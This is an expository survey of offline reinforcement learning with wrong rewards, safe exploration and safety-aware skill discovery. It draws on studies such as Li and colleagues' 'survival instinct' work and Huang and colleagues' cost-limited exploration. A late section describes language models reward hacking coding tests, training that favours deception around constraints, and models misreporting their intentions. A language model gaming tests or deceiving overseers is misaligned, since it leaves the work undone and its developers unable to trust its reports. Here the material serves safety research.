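*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, tested nine wrong rewards in four simulated environments by training an agent on each and scoring it by the true reward. Some of these proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as a traffic-control reward that counted both commuting time and emissions but in the wrong proportion. Others measured a different quantity meant to capture the same concept, or measured the right quantity over too small an area. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurred in five of the nine cases. Nearly any proxy is hackable on the set of all policies, so hackability in this formal sense is more common than actual hacking.

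Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also looked for sudden changes in behaviour as model capacity increased. Skalse and colleagues describe the typical pattern, in which true and proxy reward first rise together, then true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Greater capacity makes more policies available to an agent, much as broad data does. The parallel is loose because an offline learner with plenty of capacity still has no evidence about behaviour missing from its data.

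### How pessimism fences the learner in

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on standard datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negated true rewards. Many of the resulting policies did well anyway, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown had already seen something similar with zero and random rewards, but Li and colleagues offered a fuller explanation.

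They illustrate it with a five-by-five grid containing a key, lava and walls. The agent can step forward, turn left or turn right, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, where the agent then stays, -1 for touching lava and -0.01 for any other action. In 100 of the dataset's 500 episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it walks into the lava, and the recording stops there.

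A program that copies the most common action in each state walks into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic learner, reaches the key and scores 0.92, the best possible result, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. The wrong ones include the negated reward, which is positive for lava and negative for the key.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. It estimates the value of each recorded action from the data and subtracts the usual uncertainty penalty, here $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ for an action recorded $n$ times in that state at that step. To anything the data never shows at step $h$, it assigns a floor:

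$$V_{\min,h}\;=\;W_h-\beta(H-h+1)-1$$

Here $W_h$ is the lowest total reward the agent could receive from step $h$ to the end. A recorded action incurs at most $\beta$ in penalties, so the floor is one point below the worst the agent could do from that step on by staying inside the data.

Under the negated reward, the path into the lava earns about 1 point. The data ends there, so the floor applies: −2, minus another $\beta$ for every remaining step. The path's total is therefore roughly −1 minus those penalties. The path to the key loses 0.92 points in reward and at most $\beta/10$ per step in penalties, because it appears in 100 episodes. It therefore scores higher than the lava path, even though its reward is negative.

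Bad episodes outnumber good ones four to one in this dataset but do no harm, because the recording stops when the agent reaches the lava. If the recording had continued to the twentieth step, the data would also have covered the full lava path, and the negated reward would have made that path the better choice.

Li and colleagues generalise this into a claim about what a pessimistic learner computes. With enough pessimism and enough data, a learner given the reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves

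$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi;\tilde r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d^{\pi}(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever }\ d^{D}(s,a)=0$$

The learner maximises the reward it has, subject to never leaving the data support. This constraint follows from pessimism without being written into the algorithm. Li and colleagues call the effect a "survival instinct", although it comes only from the arithmetic. The constraint applies to the whole trajectory that follows an action. An action can be common in the data and still lead to a state where the recording broke off, as the step into the lava does, and a program that only copies recorded actions has no protection against this.

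The proof uses the set of all rewards that match the given one on the data and take any value outside it, down to some very low limit. Under each of these rewards, a sufficiently pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. One of them is the given reward minus a large penalty for every step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would score very badly under that reward, so the learned policy seldom leaves. Li and colleagues show that this reasoning applies to a range of existing algorithms.

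### Positive data bias

Staying inside the data is useful only if the data is good. Li and colleagues therefore define *positive data bias*, a property of a dataset relative to a true reward $r$ and a class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of wrong rewards that a designer might supply. Let $\Pi(\tilde r)$ be the set of policies that solve the constrained problem for $\tilde r$. The data is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if

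$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r)}\;\big[J(\pi^\star;r)-J(\pi;r)\big]\;\le\;\epsilon$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy for the true reward. (The full definition also allows for policies that solve the problem only approximately.) When $\epsilon$ is small, every wrong reward in the class leads to a policy that is nearly the best by the true standard. When it is zero, the bias is infinite, and the choice of reward within the class makes no difference.

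In Osei's cleaning room, for example, suppose the data contains no transition in which the robot lays a rug, and the owner supplies the faulty sensor reward, which counts cells without visible dirt. To reach the full count of 24 without rugs, the robot has to vacuum all four patches. It carries only one load at a time, so it must have emptied at least three loads into the bin, leaving at most one undelivered. If the data does include rug-laying, the robot can reach the same count by covering all four patches without emptying any dirt into the bin.

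The same rug-free data has no positive bias when the reward is zero everywhere. Standing still, which the data surely also shows, would then be as good a solution as any for the robot.

The theorem mainly requires that the learner be sufficiently pessimistic and that the data be positively biased for the rewards in question. The data must also cover the best policy. With enough data, the learned policy then falls short of the best one by little more than $\epsilon$ on the true reward, and it has only a small probability of leaving the data support. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it needs either a correct reward or positively biased data. They also conclude that if the data covers only safe states and some safe policy stays within the data, the learned policy will be safe with high probability whatever the reward.

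If the class includes the zero reward, every policy that stays inside the data solves the constrained problem, so $\epsilon$ is the shortfall of the worst such policy. Adding transitions can introduce a worse policy but cannot remove any, so broader data can only weaken the bias or leave it unchanged. For a specific wrong reward, the effect can go either way, because the new transitions may allow a policy that scores well on both the wrong reward and the true one.

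The constraint in this theory depends on whether a transition appears in the data at all, not on how often. Li and colleagues point out that data from an expert who occasionally makes bad choices at random can lack positive bias, even though plain copying would work well on it. Because frequency doesn't matter in the theory, it is less relevant to the difference between reward-free and task-directed data than it first seems. On the earlier estimate, a reward that penalises covering dirt only cuts the behaviour to about a third, so under this theorem data collected with that reward is as exposed to a wrong reward as data collected without it. In practice, pessimism grows gradually as examples become scarcer, so making the behaviour rarer should give some protection, but less than removing it.

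### Sixteen thousand agents with the wrong reward

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, with five learning methods. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic in a way that the theory covers. IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The Decision Transformer (DT) predicts actions from a requested score and does not explicitly maximise reward.

Their first group of tasks comes from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The hopper is a simulated body with one leg, and the walker has two. Both must move forwards quickly, and a fall ends the episode. The half-cheetah must also run forwards, but its episodes always last 1,000 steps. Each body has four datasets. The "medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" is a training record with data from many different policies, "expert" comes from a near-optimal policy, and "medium-expert"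 mixes medium and expert data. The table gives scores for ATAC, where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Data | Recorded behaviour | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
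| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the hopper's medium data, policies trained with each of the three wrong rewards outperformed those trained with the true one. Li and colleagues attribute this to a *length bias*. In many of the recorded episodes the hopper eventually falls, and the episodes in which it stays up longest also have the highest scores. A policy that avoids running out of data has to imitate those long episodes.

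The medium-replay data contains many more ways for the hopper to stay upright, including some that don't move it forward. With the true reward, ATAC does better on this data than on the medium data (101.5 against 84.8), but with the negated reward it does much worse (48.1 against 91.5). The added variety helped only when the reward was right, as sceptics of broad data predict. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt performance when no good reward is available. They note that this contradicts the common advice to collect data that is as exploratory as possible, for which they cite ExORL among other work.

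They also suggest measuring a dataset's bias by training a learner on each of the three wrong rewards, then dividing the best attainable score by how far the worst true score falls below it. With 100 as the best attainable score, this measure is about 12 for the hopper's medium data and about 2 for its medium-replay data.

In the second group of tasks, from a benchmark called Meta-World, a simulated robot arm does things like pushing an object or opening a door. Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts at each of 15 tasks, ten by a scripted policy and a hundred by the same policy with random noise added, and tested the learned policies on new goal positions. A copying policy succeeded at inserting a peg 58 per cent of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward and between 83 and 92 per cent with the wrong ones. ATAC did less well on other tasks. Copying succeeded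 at opening a drawer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for ATAC with the true reward and only 35 per cent when every reward was set to zero.

Results differed a lot between methods. DT was mostly unaffected by the reward, probably because it doesn't explicitly maximise it. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on most of the walker datasets, scoring from 1 to 15 on the medium data. But the wrong rewards may not be the cause, because Li and colleagues had also removed the transitions in which the body falls. When they removed those transitions but kept the true reward, CQL's score on the walker's medium data dropped from 81 to 2.

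Li and colleagues chose the pessimism setting separately for each dataset and reward, trying up to four values and keeping the one with the best true score. A designer who has only a wrong reward cannot do this, so the reported scores are probably higher than such a designer could expect. They used fresh random seeds for the final results, which guards against luck in the tuning runs but does not remove this advantage.

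### Deleting the costly transitions

The safety claim suggests deleting everything unsafe from the data and then running an ordinary pessimistic learner. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which a simulated point or car performs tasks and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. They removed every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared these with the best specialised safe-learning method on each dataset. The specialised methods used all the data, including the unsafe transitions, and were given the benchmark's cost limit.

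With this crude filter, ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 datasets and PSPI on six, compared with seven for the best specialised methods. The filter needs only a label for each bad transition, not a model of the constraint.

On the four circle datasets, though, the recipe failed, with ATAC's costs between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, because the specialised methods did poorly too. But on one of the two point versions, the best specialised method kept its cost at 0.69 of the limit, where ATAC reached 2.79, and on the other it was only 5 per cent over. Something in the deleted data, or in the way that method used it, evidently helped, possibly because a neural network has no sharp boundary between what is in its data and what is not. If the deleted states lie between recorded ones, the network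 may treat them as familiar.

Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, with three training runs per setting. The agents had the correct task reward throughout, so the experiment tests whether deletion can replace an explicit safety constraint. It does not test how well the filter would work if the task reward favoured the deleted behaviour.

### How much depends on episodes that end early

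The most surprising results come from datasets in which failure cuts the recording short. In the half-cheetah data, where failure does not end the recording, wrong rewards at best did about as well as copying in most cases. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues introduced the difference between how success and failure are recorded. The original environment records 500 steps whether the arm succeeds or fails. They changed it to end the episode on success with a special flag, which the learner treats as staying at the goal forever. They acknowledge that data from the original version would generally have no positive bias.

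Removing the falls from the hopper and walker data was essential. When an episode ends, the learner treats the agent as remaining in the final state, so falling over would count as a way of staying inside the data. The negated reward makes this worse because it penalises the hopper for every step it spends upright. By Li and colleagues' account, data that retains the harmful behaviour would not keep the agent safe. Their results show how well a learner can ignore a bad reward after someone has removed the worst outcomes from the data.

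Reward-free data usually resembles the half-cheetah data. Episodes from ExORL's explorers averaged 1,000 steps, and Jacq and colleagues switched off the rule that ends an episode when the body falls. Li and colleagues didn't test data from a curiosity-driven explorer. The closest they used was D4RL's "random" data, recorded by an untrained policy, and those results depended heavily on the method. For the half-cheetah, ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, right or wrong. CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and −5.4 with the negated one, so the method that did better with the true reward was also hurt more by a wrong one.

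If early endings explain so much, one could argue that varied data does no harm of its own and only lacks a protection that other data has by chance. Comparing medium with medium-replay data doesn't settle this, because the two differ in quality as well as variety. The hopper's recorded behaviour averages a score of 44 in the medium data and 15 in the medium-replay data.

The half-cheetah's expert data gives a cleaner test because early endings play no part in it. Under the negated reward, ATAC scores 93.1 with expert data alone but 41.0 when medium data is mixed in, almost exactly what it scores with medium data alone. Under the true reward, the mixture lowers the score by only 2.5 points. The hopper and the walker show the same pattern. On the mixture, ATAC with the negated reward scores within about a point of its result on medium data alone, and far below its result on expert data. Adding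 worse behaviour to the data therefore led the policy trained on the wrong reward to adopt it, and the half-cheetah results show that this effect does not depend on episodes ending early.

These learners mostly lost speed. With the negated reward and the hopper's medium-replay data, PSPI kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0 in every run. The true reward pays one point per step for staying up and further points for moving forwards, so the hopper was probably standing nearly still. ATAC's hopper stayed up for 910 steps on average, compared with 998 on the medium data. Its walker dropped further, from 1,000 steps to 817, with wide variation between runs. Broader data made these agents much less useful and, under this reward, somewhat less safe, although neither dataset included the falls themselves.

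The wrong rewards were also unlike the mistakes that designers make. Zeros and random numbers carry no information about the task, and *Correlated Proxies* observed that nobody would take a negated reward for a reasonable proxy. A dangerous proxy looks right and differs from the true reward only for certain behaviour, like the sensor that cannot detect what is under rugs. How far such a proxy can be exploited depends on whether the data contains that behaviour, which a very broad dataset could lack and a quite narrow one could have in abundance. Van Remmerden and colleagues' cruder factory reward is closer to a realistic mistake, though their ranking of the datasets under it was tentative.

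### Protection from wrong goals, and from right ones

Whether data has a positive bias depends on the true reward. The half-cheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so negating it nearly amounts to rewarding backward running. Trained on expert data with the negated reward, ATAC still learns to run forwards at full speed. That suits a designer who wanted forward running and made a sign error, but a designer who wanted the half-cheetah to run backwards would get the same policy.

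Data that makes every reward produce the same good behaviour cannot serve two goals that call for different behaviour. This is a serious difficulty for using narrow data in the reward-free setting, where the data is meant to serve goals that nobody has chosen yet. However, a designer can try to leave out only the behaviour that no later goal should include. The cleaning robot's data could be broad enough to cover every route through the house and every order of cleaning the rooms, yet contain no examples of laying a rug over dirt. Li and colleagues' safety result requires little more than this, provided that somebody can recognise the unsafe states in advance.

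Narrow data has another drawback when the learner plans with a model of the environment estimated from that data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies the case in which the reward is correct but the model is wrong. It calls a model exploitable if some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under the model and in the real environment. This is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, just as it is for rewards, and even a finite set gives no guarantee against it. The paper therefore defines a weaker standard and derives a planning horizon within which a model can meet it. More coverage can help a learner that relies on its model beyond the data, because accurate predictions leave less room for such errors. Pessimism handles the same problem by keeping the learner where its model is reliable, but the learner then gives up whatever lies outside that region.

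Li and colleagues suggest that learning from good examples alone could spare designers from collecting hateful speech to teach a system to avoid it, or from harming patients to learn what harms them. They also warn that if a bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, a learner may learn the wrong behaviour even with the right reward. If the cleaning robot hid dirt under rugs in every logged episode, a pessimistic learner would keep hiding dirt however carefully the owner rewrote the reward. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about gender and racial biases in recorded human decisions, which are hard to correct by attaching a new reward to the data.

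## The case for limiting harm while the data is collected

Li and colleagues' filter deleted unsafe transitions after the data had been collected. If a robot breaks a vase while exploring, deleting the transition removes the breakage from the dataset but does not prevent the damage.

Proponents of safe exploration agree that varied data is useful, but they want to stop agents from behaving harmfully while they collect it. Exploring in the physical world can cause harm directly, as when a self-driving car tries out manoeuvres to see what happens. Some agents also store what they learn as reusable behaviours, or skills, and any later task that uses a dangerous skill repeats the danger. Exploring in a simulator avoids the direct harm, but dangerous skills are still a problem if they are later used on a real robot.

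### Exploring within a cost limit

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, give the explorer no reward but tell it how much each action costs in each state. Let $J(\pi;c)$ be the average total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, on a scale where no episode costs more than 1. A policy is safe if

$$J(\pi;c)\;\le\;\tau$$

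where $\tau$ is a limit that the owner sets. With high probability, the explorer must meet this limit in every episode, including the first.

For example, suppose the cost $c$ of an episode is 1 if the robot breaks a vase and 0 otherwise. Then $J(\pi;c)$ is the chance of a broken vase, and $\tau=0.1$ allows breakage in one of every ten episodes on average. Over 10,000 episodes of exploration, the robot could break a thousand vases. "Safe" here means only that the average cost stays within the limit.

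An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot reliably avoid costly actions. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that it starts with a baseline policy $\pi^0$ whose cost is below the limit by a known margin $\kappa$. This policy doesn't have to be good at any task. They consider the assumption realistic because many engineering systems already run on rules verified to be safe, and a designer can otherwise train a baseline policy to imitate experts.

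The explorer builds a model of the environment from its data. For each policy it also computes an uncertainty $U(\pi)$, which is an upper limit on how wrong the model could be about that policy's total reward or cost. In the version for small finite environments, the explorer runs only the baseline at first. Once the baseline's estimated cost plus its uncertainty is below $\tau-\kappa/2$, the explorer may run any policy that satisfies

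$$\hat J(\pi;c)+U(\pi)\;\le\;\tau$$

and it picks the most uncertain of these. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the baseline breaks a vase in 4 per cent of episodes, so that $\kappa$ is 0.06. The explorer sticks to the baseline until its estimated cost plus uncertainty falls below 0.07. After that, a policy with an estimated cost of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.06 qualifies, while one with the same estimated cost and an uncertainty of 0.2 has to wait. Policies that differ from the baseline in only a few steps tend to qualify early, and data from them reduces the uncertainty about policies that differ more.

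Exploration ends when every qualifying policy has an uncertainty below a threshold $T$. The owner then supplies a reward and a new cost limit, which may be unrelated to the one used during exploration. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner finds a policy that meets the new limit and performs nearly as well as the best policy that does.

It may seem odd that data collected under one safety rule can serve a goal with a different rule. The proof relies on mixing policies. Take a policy $\tilde\pi$ that breaks a vase in every episode. The explorer could never run it all the time, but it could run it in a fraction $\gamma$ of episodes and run the baseline in the rest. The average cost would then be $0.04+0.96\gamma$, which stays within the limit of 0.1 as long as $\gamma$ is at most one in sixteen (or somewhat less, once uncertainty is included). Huang and colleagues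 define $U$ so that a mixture is at least as uncertain as the weighted average of its parts. When exploration ends, the uncertainty of every qualifying mixture is below $T$, and therefore

$$\gamma\,U(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;U(\text{mixture})\;\le\;T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad U(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;T/\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 1/16$, the model's error about the vase-breaking policy is at most $16T$. The explorer can make this error arbitrarily small by lowering $T$ and collecting more data.

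The guarantee therefore depends on the data containing some harmful behaviour, at a limited rate. Huang and colleagues require the limit to be above zero and the baseline to be strictly below it. With a limit of zero, the explorer could never run a policy that breaks vases, so the data could not serve a later goal that required breaking one. A limit on average harm also suits some harms better than others, since an owner can budget for broken vases but probably not for a fatal car crash.

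Under these assumptions, exploration needs at most about this many episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2\Delta_{\min}^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the limit during exploration and the cost of the safest possible policy, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest such gap under any limit the owner might set. Without any constraints, the method needs about $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the best earlier result for unconstrained exploration. The title's claim of "nearly no additional" data is true only if the gaps are treated as constants. $\Delta$ can't be larger than the limit, so in the vase example it is at most 0.1, which multiplies the bound by at least 100. If the owner later sets an equally strict limit on something else, the factor is at least 10,000. These are upper bounds, so the method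 may need fewer episodes, but the bounds grow quickly as the limit becomes stricter.

### Skills that only have to differ

In *unsupervised skill discovery*, an agent without a task learns a whole set of behaviours for later use. The designer gives the policy an extra input $z$, and each value of $z$ selects one skill. At the start of an episode the agent draws a $z$ at random and acts on it. A second neural network, $q$, looks at each transition and tries to guess which $z$ the agent was following. The agent's reward for the step is

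$$r(s,s',z)\;=\;\log q(z\mid s,s')$$

With eight equally likely skills, the reward for a transition is $\log(1/8)$, or about −2.1, if $q$ assigns all eight the same probability, and 0 if it assigns probability 1 to the correct skill. Maximising this reward raises a lower bound on the *mutual information* between skills and transitions, which measures how much an observer learns about the skill from watching the agent move.

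The agent's behaviour affects the reward only by making the skill easier or harder for $q$ to identify. If one skill delivers dirt to the bin and another covers the dirt with a rug, $q$ can easily tell them apart. It can do so equally well if both skills deliver the dirt to the bin but come from different corners of the room, so the reward does not favour the second pair of skills over the first.

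In practice, the objective can even favour dangerous skills. Maximising distinguishability alone often produces skills that hardly move, because $q$ can tell poses apart by tiny differences. Newer methods therefore reward distance as well:

$$r(s,s',z)\;=\;\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le d(x,y)$$

The function $\phi$ turns each state into a point on a map, and $d$ limits how far apart $\phi$ may place two states. Each skill $z$ is a direction on this map, and the agent earns more reward the further it travels in that direction. This favours large, energetic movements, which are more likely to break something. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang (2025) tested METRA, a leading method of this type, on a simulated cheetah. The cheetah flipped over in all three training runs, 56, 56 and 83 per cent of the time, which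 could damage a real robot.

### A critic that predicts failure

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, worked with a simulated two-armed robot that learns to push, grasp and turn a box. They counted five conditions as unsafe: a joint comes within 5 per cent of its limits, a joint turns too fast, a hand moves faster than 2 metres per second, a contact force on the robot reaches 100 newtons, or the box ends up out of reach.

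A *safety critic*, which is another neural network, estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach an unsafe state after taking a given action. The policy then maximises

$$Q_{\text{skill}}(s,a,z)\;-\;\lambda\big(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)-\epsilon\big)$$

The first term is the expected skill-discovery reward, the second is the predicted probability of failure, and $\epsilon$ is the failure probability the designer accepts. Training raises the weight $\lambda$ when failures exceed $\epsilon$ and lowers it when they don't.

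A skill that is safe when the robot starts from rest may be dangerous right after another skill. Kim and colleagues therefore had the robot perform three randomly chosen skills in a row during training. When they later varied how long each skill lasted, the share of episodes without a violation hardly changed. It declined slowly when they extended the episodes beyond the training length, but stayed above 90 per cent.

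They then trained a controller to move and turn the box by choosing one skill after another. The controller received no information about safety. With unconstrained skills, it learned faster than a robot that started from scratch with a safety critic, but almost every episode contained a safety violation. The safe skills beat both alternatives on performance, safety and learning speed. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller had less to search through because the unsafe actions had been removed. If so, the missing variety would mostly have slowed learning in these tasks.

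This result supports the argument from reuse, since one round of safety training protected three later tasks. It does not show that exploration can be safe, because the critic learned what was dangerous from failures in 16,000 simulated copies of the robot. A physical robot can't learn this way without breaking. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a method for learning skills on real robots. It also uses a critic, which has to keep every skill within a set of safe states that the designer defines by hand, and the policy does much of its practice in a learned world model.

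### Human preferences and example videos

A written list of unsafe states covers only what its author thought of. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. They would have a person watch the training and repeatedly choose the better of two short clips. From these choices a network learns a reward $r_{\text{human}}$, on the assumption that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total. If the totals differ by 1, for instance, the model expects the person to choose the higher one 73 per cent of the time. The agent then maximises

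$$r\;=\;\alpha\,r_{\text{human}}+r_{\text{skill}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more acceptable but less varied skills. The right value is hard to know in advance, and trying several would require collecting human feedback each time. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore also trained a version that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can adjust it after training. When $\alpha$ is zero, the agent behaves much as it would without feedback.

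They tested the skills in a round room with four hazardous areas. A controller had to use the learned skills to reach random goals, with no information about where the hazards were. With preference-guided skills, it reached 98.5 per cent of the goals at an average cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5 per cent at a cost of 12.0 with unguided skills. Guidance therefore cut the cost by a little less than half while barely reducing the share of goals reached. Another method, which puts the human reward first and adds variety afterwards, lowered the cost to 3.9 but reached only 69 per cent of the goals. Some of the remaining cost with guided skills may arise because the agent had practised one skill per episode from the centre of the room, whereas the controller started anywhere and could switch skills at every step. Kim and colleagues had trained their robot on sequences of skills to avoid this kind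 of mismatch.

A formula standing in for a person supplied most of the preferences. To test real feedback, the researchers themselves made 1,400 choices in about an hour, and the results were similar though noisier. With only 40 choices, the skills were no more acceptable than unguided ones. Training also begins without human feedback, because clips of a flailing agent give a person nothing useful to compare, so the agent explores without restraint during this phase.

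A designer can supply example videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour instead of comparing clips. DoDont trains a classifier on such videos and uses its scores to guide skill discovery. Yang compared it with METRA on a simulated cheetah, using only images as input. The cheetah flipped in more than 70 per cent of episodes with METRA, and still did so in more than 35 per cent with DoDont. Yang found that the classifier used the colour of the ground to distinguish normal postures from flips, so it gave high scores to bad behaviour that the videos did not show.

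Yang's own method replaces the videos with a written instruction. A large pretrained model either writes a short program that scores each state or compares the camera image with phrases such as "agent flips over". The skill reward is multiplied by 1 in acceptable states and 0 in the others. With a program that checked the angle of the cheetah's body, flips fell to zero in all three runs. The method also did best on the image-based version, but the comparison comes from the inventor of one of the methods compared and covers only three runs of each.

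The same experiments suggest that some rules are much easier to state than others. A score that Yang wrote by hand, 1 for safe regions and 0 for hazardous ones, kept agents out of forbidden areas better than any other method. A hand-written penalty for flipping did badly. *COLLIE* (2026) is a newer method that learns from little feedback, as few as 100 pieces in its image-based tests. It avoided fixed hazardous areas nearly as well as a learner with perfect information, and it also avoided some unwanted movements.

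### Labels for kinds of behaviour

Comparing two clips becomes inefficient when a designer wants many different skills, since it makes little sense to ask whether a good jump is better than a good run. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (April 2026) proposed asking a person to name what a clip shows, for example "running", or to mark it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The method assigns an equal share of the skills to each wanted category. In addition to the usual rewards for variety and exploration, a skill receives more reward when the network predicts its assigned category from the agent's movements.

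The chance that a comparison is informative about a wanted category provably shrinks in proportion to the number of categories, but the chance that a label is informative does not. In a simple room where the categories were directions of travel, preference-guided skills began to miss some directions once there were four, while label-guided skills covered all of them more evenly, with up to sixteen directions. On four simulated bodies, the new method generally scored better than earlier ones after further training on specific tasks.

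The paper presents labels as a remedy for "unsafe, unethical, or misaligned behaviours", but its experiments measure relevance and task scores, not harm. A labeller who has to choose between "running" and "irrelevant" would probably label a cheetah running dangerously fast as "running". Labels are also less objective than they look. When the researchers labelled 400 clips from the simple room themselves, they disagreed with the simulated labeller 30 per cent of the time, partly over paths that ended just outside the target area.

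### Shaping motives as well as actions

All these methods restrict what an agent does. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that designers should also influence why the agent does it. They are writing about language models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, for instance on coding tasks. They use "motivations" to mean internal features that persist across situations and affect how a model's behaviour carries over to new ones, rather than feelings.

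Suppose a model finds a way to pass a program's tests without solving the problem. It may represent itself as a helper in a confusing environment, or as a cheat who has found a loophole. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first. Riché and colleagues see a danger in this but also an opportunity, because a designer can encourage the better motive without making the model give up any reward. One way is to change the instructions the model sees during training. They cite research by Anthropic, an AI company, in which such instructions changed how reward hacking affected a model's behaviour elsewhere, even though its behaviour on the training tasks stayed the same.

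They use the same point to criticise restrictions on actions. If a constraint blocks behaviour that earns a high reward, training will favour any way around it, including deception. In a reply to a reader, Riché and colleagues say that shaping motives creates less of this pressure, or none, because the model can still earn the full reward.

This is an argument for research, and its authors acknowledge its gaps. None of the evidence they cite separates the effect of motives from that of actions. Training might also produce a model that describes its intentions as good while something else drives its behaviour. Even if they are right, the proposal is hard to apply to the datasets considered so far, because a stored transition has no field for a motive.

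### A filter is an early statement of the goal

The main objection to limiting harm during collection is that the designer must decide what counts as harm before knowing what the data is for. The designer can get this wrong, just as they can get a reward wrong. But a wrong reward is easier to correct, because the designer can relabel the data, while any behaviour that a filter prevented is missing from the data and can't be relabelled.

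Flipping shows how quickly this can become a problem. Yang treats it as a danger to the robot, but Hussonnois and colleagues list backflips among the skills they want a simulated cheetah to learn, and flipping was one of the walker's four tasks in ExORL. Data collected under Yang's rule would contain almost nothing a learner could use to learn a backflip. Similarly, an owner who bans the cleaning robot from handling rugs may later want it to lay one on a clean floor.

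A faulty filter can also let harm through. A skill-discovery method seeks the most varied behaviour the filter accepts, so it will tend to find behaviour the filter wrongly accepts. DoDont's classifier gave high scores to flips that it did not recognise, which is reward hacking during data collection. By the reasoning in Li and colleagues' theorem, a pessimistic learner would then treat those flips as well-supported behaviour.

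One answer is that a filter is easier to design than a reward, because it only has to exclude behaviour that no owner is likely to want, rather than specify what the robot should do. Kim and colleagues' limits on joints and contact forces meet this standard fairly well, and Yang's results suggest that simple rules about places are reliable too. This answer works less well for actions that are harmful only in some contexts, such as laying a rug.

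Huang and colleagues' theorem is a stronger reply because it shows that a limit on exploration need not rule out later goals that break the limit. Exploring this way requires more data and causes some actual harm, and the theorem does not cover the skill-discovery methods, none of which guarantees a minimum amount of every behaviour. The adjustable version of Human-Aligned Skill Discovery also keeps the behaviour it discourages available, since a user can set $\alpha$ to zero. But anyone who can do that can also use the harmful skills, so this version loses the protection of not having them at all.

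It is also possible to collect the missing data later. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, train a policy offline that does its main task and also gathers new data at the edge of what the existing data covers. If the policy earned a reward simply for being at the edge, it could go there and stop. They therefore reward it for moving, with a bonus for each step $s'-s$ of

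$$w_1(s)\,\nabla U(s)\cdot(s'-s)\;+\;w_2(s)\,W\nabla U(s)\cdot(s'-s)$$

Here $U(s)$ is the uncertainty about state $s$, and $\nabla U(s)$ points in the direction where it rises fastest. The first term draws the agent towards a chosen level of uncertainty from either side, because $w_1$ changes sign at that level. The matrix $W$ rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards moving along the edge, and $w_2$ is greatest at the chosen level. The policy does not change while it is in use, so designers can test it thoroughly beforehand. After collecting new data, they can add it to the old data and retrain the policy.

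Roknilamouki and colleagues have so far tested this method only with a point moving on a plane, and they supplied the uncertainty as a known formula. The method measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how harmful. If a filter shaped the original data, part of the edge of the data is where the filter stopped the agent. A policy that explores there will approach both behaviour that the designer meant to exclude and behaviour that the filter excluded by mistake.

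## Must an agent have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it?

Researchers disagree about whether a designer should want to filter all harmful behaviour out of a dataset. Some argue that the data must include harmful behaviour, because a learned reward or cost is reliable only where it has examples, and a learner that has never seen harm cannot recognise it. Others argue that a learner that keeps to the behaviour in safe data never gets near harm, so it doesn't need to recognise it.

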